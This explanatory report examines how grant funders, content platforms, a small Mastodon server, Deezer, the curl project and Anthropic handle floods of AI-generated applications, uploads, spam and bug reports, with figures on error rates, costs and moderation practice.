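NIH also does not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas. If it detects AI after awarding a grant, it can withhold funds, end the grant or refer the case for a misconduct investigation. That rule is harder to enforce than the limit, because detecting AI writing is harder than counting applications.

Both arXiv and NIH have chosen to ration submissions for now. NIH's limits are likely to last longer, because grant applicants must give a real name and an institution.

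### Grant proposals after ChatGPT

Applications to 12 research funders in seven national or regional systems rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). The figure comes from Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon of University College London. Rees expects AI agents that write and submit whole applications to make matters worse. He also says AI help makes proposals harder to tell apart, because "the quality floor rises, but the ceiling stays the same".

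As with job applications, AI is only part of the explanation for the rise in applications. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, which support researchers early in their careers, about 60% more than the year before. It plans to award 373 grants, so fewer than 5% of applicants will succeed. But *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus* ("Science in application mode"; Think Ordo!, 2026) notes that the council had also widened eligibility to anyone within ten years of their doctorate. In Britain, *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) points to tighter budgets, which leave researchers competing harder for fewer opportunities.

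UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, plans to make grant decisions much faster. Its plans include managing demand, reforming peer review and using AI, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). In September 2026, it announced changes to its assessment process, partly in response to generative AI.

Also that month, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had eliminated half of the proposals in a call for cybersecurity research before a person had read them. Researchers objected, and within two weeks CRANE, the organization behind the call, agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). Job applicants rarely win such a reassessment,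 because they don't know who else the software rejected or how.

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) gives an idea of how many good proposals such a cull could lose. He had six freely available models score 2,267 British grant applications and compared their scores with the original reviewers'. The best model's scores, averaged over ten runs, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average.

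If the scores follow a bell curve, a funder that used that model to reject the lower half of its proposals would lose about 35% of the proposals that reviewers would have put in the top fifth, compared with 50% if it rejected half at random. If it rejected only the lowest tenth, it would lose about 4% of them, compared with 10% at random. Yusuf suggests using models to flag the weakest proposals for quick rejection, which the second calculation supports far more than the first. CRANE may have used a better model.

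Individual human reviewers' scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with each other and 0.19 with the model's. The gap was much wider at the final stage, where funding panel members' scores had a correlation of 0.38 with each other and 0.14 with the model's. A model could therefore replace one of several early reviewers with little loss, but it would be a poor substitute for the panel.

Rees and Wilsdon oppose a ban on AI in proposals because funders couldn't enforce it, and Rees says that detectors produce huge numbers of false positives. He would rather have funders judge what an AI agent can't simulate, such as a researcher's record of delivering good ideas. That would make grants depend more on reputation, which is hardest on newcomers. Rees wants funders to adjust for career stage, but applicants for Starting Grants have had little time to build a record, and the proposal is often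 the best evidence they can offer.

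## What has happened where language models moderate content and triage requests?

TikTok receives more videos every two seconds than the European Research Council received applications for its 2027 Starting Grants. Khusoko reports that TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, roughly 0.5% of all uploads, so users must have uploaded about 37 billion that quarter.

At that volume, a gate needs an extremely low false positive rate. The detector in the example of the employer with 100,000 applications wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones. On TikTok, the same rate would remove about 370 million good videos in a quarter, twice as many videos as the company removed in total. TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million of the videos it had removed, which is 4.8% of removals but only about one in 4,200 uploads. It presumably made other mistakes that nobody contested.

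### Platforms replace human reviewers

Social media companies have used conventional classifiers for years, with people reviewing many of the harder cases. Language models are now taking over that review. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would soon rely less on the outside firms that supply its human moderators. Meta had recently begun testing tools built on language models. It said it would introduce them over the next few years, once they consistently did better than its current methods, according to Social Media Today.

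The change seems to have happened faster than that. At Meta, language models have already taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta wants them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain kinds of content by the end of 2026.

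Meta's case for the models rests on its own tests. In May 2025 it wrote that they were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", as WYSU (2025) reported. In early tests, its newer systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and cut error rates by more than 60%, according to daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. A lower threshold for flagging posts could by itself explain the first result, but if Meta measured both results on the same posts, the models are better at this task. Even so, a combined error rate can fall while either false alarms or missed violations rise, and no outside researchers seem to have compared Meta's models with its reviewers. People still oversee high-risk decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts Meta has disabled.

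The saving is easier to estimate. At the prices used earlier, judging a 150-word message costs 0.6 cents with a model and 31 cents with a person. The figure for a person assumes pay of $25 an hour. Moderators at outside firms may earn much less, but even at $5 an hour a person costs ten times as much as the model. Video costs more to process than text, whether a person or a model does it.

Consistency is harder to assess. A model doesn't get tired, but as in hiring, it can give different answers to the same item.

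TikTok publishes more figures than Meta, though they don't separate language models from older classifiers. In August 2025 it announced that it would lay off hundreds of British moderators as it shifted to AI. OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025) classed this as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm, because nobody had yet reported actual harm. In the EU, TikTok had 3,738 moderators in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Drecksler, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). It took down about 104 million uploads there in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review.

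For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported 112 million removals in the EU and said that 97.6% of its automated decisions had later proved accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. If that rate applies to all the automated removals, about 2.5 million were mistakes. The accuracy rate doesn't measure how many violations the software missed. Removals fell by about 7% from the earlier reporting period, which could mean that people broke the rules less often or that the software missed more violations.

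Cutting human reviewers could make such misses harder to notice. The company can use reviewers' decisions as an independent measure of drift, which it would lose if it checked its models mainly against other models. Users' reports catch some misses, but people rarely report posts they like.

### A small server with a good question

Kyle Kingsbury helps screen applicants to a much smaller site, a server for about 600 queer people interested in leather and kink. It belongs to Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers. Applicants write a sentence or two about themselves and their connection to the community. According to *The future of forums is lies, I guess* (2025), a post on his blog aphyr, only a handful of spammers had got in over almost six years.

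In July 2025, an applicant called "mrfr" wrote that they valued consent and were drawn to particular practices. Kingsbury thought the text sounded slightly like a language model, but also that some real applicants write that way, and he approved the application. A few hours later, the account posted an advertisement for a report on graphene batteries from the company Market Research Future.

Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers, and each application suited the server. On a server with seven users, "mrfr" claimed to be a creative thinker who enjoyed experimental art. On one with a nihilist theme, the applicant claimed to be drawn to "existential reflection", and the moderators rejected the application. Kingsbury strongly suspects that a program read each server's description and had a language model write the application. He argues that a person who had looked at these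 servers would have seen that they were small and well moderated, and moved on. He phoned the company but had not heard back, so he doesn't know whether it ran the campaign or had hired someone who did.

The question had worked because a community member could write a plausible answer in a minute, while a spammer had to research a community of 600 people to advertise to them. A language model removes most of that work, so small servers are no longer protected by not being worth the effort. According to Kingsbury, such bots had been on Twitter and other large networks for years.

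Moderators caught this campaign because it was careless. All the accounts used one name and linked to one website, so administrators who compared notes soon saw the pattern. Kingsbury expects later campaigns to be better. He sees no reliable way to reject such applications without also rejecting people looking for a community, and thinks forums like his may become untenable, perhaps in five or ten years.

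He considers several remedies. Interviews would take more time than volunteers have. Requiring new members to meet a moderator in person would shut out people who are isolated or hide their sexuality, and they may need the forum most. Tim Bray commented under the post that his own server, CoSocial, deals with the problem by charging $50 a year. Bray doubts that any existing spam business could survive that fee, and thinks a much smaller one would be enough.

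The Storm campaign's figures support him. Its pharmacy spam earned about $4 per million messages, so a spammer would need to send 12.5 million from one account to recover a $50 fee. Moderators would close the account long before that. But a fee also keeps out people who can't or won't pay, which is why Clarke rejected one for *Clarkesworld*. A club whose members stay for years can probably charge more easily than a magazine that rejects most of what it receives.

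### Music that earns nothing

A music streaming service can accept AI-generated tracks and take away what they earn. Deezer wrote in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. They draw only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent.

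Streaming services pay for music according to how often it is played, so a fraudster can upload tracks, have software play them and collect the royalties. If AI tracks draw 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, genuine plays of AI tracks make up about 0.3% of all streams.

Taking away the reward resembles the complaints that cut sellers of pirated software off from their banks. Both leave the item alone and target the income, which is *v* in the condition for when sending pays. Deezer doesn't have to decide whether a track is any good. Mislabeling a musician's track also does less harm than deleting it would, since the track loses recommendations but stays online.

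When Deezer stops recommending a track, it hurts uploaders who hope for real listeners. Uploaders who use software to play their tracks don't need recommendations, so they lose money only if the service detects the fake plays and refuses to pay for them.

Deezer also has much less reach than the card networks had. Nearly every seller of pirated software needed Visa or Mastercard, whereas an uploader can offer the same track to many streaming services. If the others still pay, one service's refusal hardly changes the uploader's income. That, along with how little the tracks cost to make, may be part of why uploaders keep submitting them.

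### The flood of bug reports at curl

The curl project also tried removing its reward for reporting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, and then received more reports than ever. Its software transfers data over the internet, and many other programs and devices depend on it. Anyone can report a vulnerability, and until early 2026 the project paid a reward, or bug bounty, for real ones. The maintainers judge the reports themselves, so in this case the senders are the ones using language models.

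*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handled security reports before the problem was at its worst. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, and six other experienced maintainers received three or four reports a week, most of them wrong. Somebody usually replied within an hour, but checking a claim could take from a few hours to several days and usually involved several people.

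During 2025, many reporters began sending in whatever a language model had produced, including invented flaws. The maintainers first tried simple defenses, according to LWN. They added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and after that nobody did. They banned offenders, who could open another account the next day. Stenberg also shamed some of them in public, which helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards.

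According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), invented reports had practically disappeared by April, but reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Between 15% and 16% were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before reporters used AI, and more of the rest than before described real bugs that were not security problems.

| Time | Reports | What curl did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | Paid for real vulnerabilities |
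| February 2026 | Many of them invented | Had just ended the rewards |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | Checked them without paying |
| July 2026 | None accepted | Closed the form for a month |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day | Moved less serious reports into public view |

If each report takes one person two hours, which is low by Stenberg's description, the seven maintainers would each have spent about an hour a week on reports in September 2025, two hours a week in May 2026, and 20 hours in the October week. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that he was working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours.

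It isn't clear how much ending the rewards contributed to the better reports. When someone asked on social media what the project had changed, Stenberg answered "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In a poll he called unscientific, maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Those projects can't all have just dropped a bounty, so better models probably explain most of the rise in good reports. Ending the rewards may still have discouraged some people from sending invented reports.

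Removing the reward plainly didn't reduce the total number of reports. Stenberg noted in March that not one reporter had questioned the lack of a reward. Some presumably wanted credit for finding a flaw, or practice, or a safer curl. Removing a reward deters people who are after money, as most spammers were.

The better reports are also harder to manage than the bad ones. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects the suggestion that he disregard AI-written reports, because many identify real flaws and ignoring them would leave users exposed. He writes that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. A detector for machine writing would therefore flag them all. Most reports now include a demonstration that a maintainer can run to see something go wrong. Producing one used to be the hard part of a reporter's job.

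Deciding whether a bug matters still takes judgment. Models find strange combinations of options that no real program is likely to use, and their users tend to call any odd behavior a vulnerability. Anthropic's own scanner also labels ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the company scanned curl's code at the project's request and sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on November 5. The maintainers confirmed only five (11%) as vulnerabilities. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as no bug at all and one as completely wrong. Following the advice in the wrong report would have created the flaw it warned about.

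Since October 26, curl has required reporters to post less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the two highest levels of severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives criminals slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, but he sees no way to avoid it. The total work stays the same, but more people may share it.

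The maintainers have also set a stricter threshold for calling something a vulnerability. They can't raise it very far, because if they refuse to register a real flaw in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will register it. After a steep rise in AI-assisted proposals for code changes, they limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026.

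The flood may end when the models run out of flaws to find. Stenberg reports a suggestion that it will level off within a few years, as it did with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program random input until it breaks. But each repair and new feature can add flaws, and the models that look for them keep improving.

### Who is asking the model?

The companies that make these models also screen users' requests, partly with misuse classifiers, which are programs that look for dangerous requests and answers, such as help with breaking into a network. These classifiers rely largely on what the text says. Stenberg, who maintains curl, might ask a model to find a flaw in it that lets an outsider take control of a computer, and a criminal might type exactly the same sentence. A classifier given only the text has to block both requests or allow both.

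This problem is worse when few such requests come from criminals. If one in a thousand did, more than nine in ten flags from the detector in the hiring example would fall on people who need the help, such as curl's maintainers.

Anthropic has responded to the problem partly by choosing who gets access. Under Project Glasswing, it offered its latest model to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports them, according to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. It has since given outside evaluators, including the testing organization METR, "employee-like access" to its models.

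Anthropic still relies on judging the text of requests, however. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard he thought more capable models required. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei calls such delays costly. This suggests that developers have added identity checks for their strongest models but still need filters that read requests in order to release a model to everyone, though one company's practice is weak evidence about the whole industry.

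A developer can withhold what the attacker wants, which a mail provider never could. Withholding a model also denies it to honest customers, and works only until a rival offers something similar. Identity checks have the same weakness they had with merchant accounts, because criminals can buy access from the illegal resellers that the NCSC described.

### What large and small gates can afford

Large platforms have the same advantage of scale as large mail providers. If a detection team costs $10 million a year, that is about 5 cents for each of TikTok's 189 million monthly users in the EU, but almost $17,000 for each of Kingsbury's 600 members.

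Small gatekeepers can now rent a language model, which reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. At the prices used earlier, judging one application to a Mastodon server would cost less than a cent. But the model would have only the few sentences that persuaded Kingsbury, who was already suspicious of machine writing. A large platform can also check what an account did last week, which other accounts share its connection, and how many people have complained about it. Kingsbury's server had also seen only a handful of spammers in six years, far too few to train a classifier.

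| Gate | What it has to work with | Where it seems to be heading |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and TikTok | Own models, account histories, users' reports, human appeals | Low but persistent abuse, though the misses are uncounted |
| Deezer | A label, control over recommendations | Low but persistent abuse, with uploads still arriving |
| Small Mastodon servers | Volunteers' judgment, fees, personal contacts | Access by identity or payment |
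| curl | Seven maintainers and public volunteers | Rationing, after a month of closure |
| Anthropic's newest models | Misuse classifiers, selected users | Closed to the public for now, with access by identity for a few |

The entries for the Mastodon servers and Anthropic are the least certain, because Kingsbury had not changed his server's rules when he wrote and Amodei described the pause as temporary.

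Small gatekeepers have some freedom that large ones lack. The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, 2026, so that they could rest. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced the break two weeks ahead. TikTok can't turn away every upload for a month. A small community can also require, for example, an introduction from a current member, which would be absurd on a platform with millions of users.

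Small communities can also share information about applicants, as the Mastodon administrators did when they noticed the same name on several servers. Like the blacklists that mail providers share, a common list of suspicious applicants would harm anyone listed by mistake. In a niche community, that person may have nowhere else to apply.
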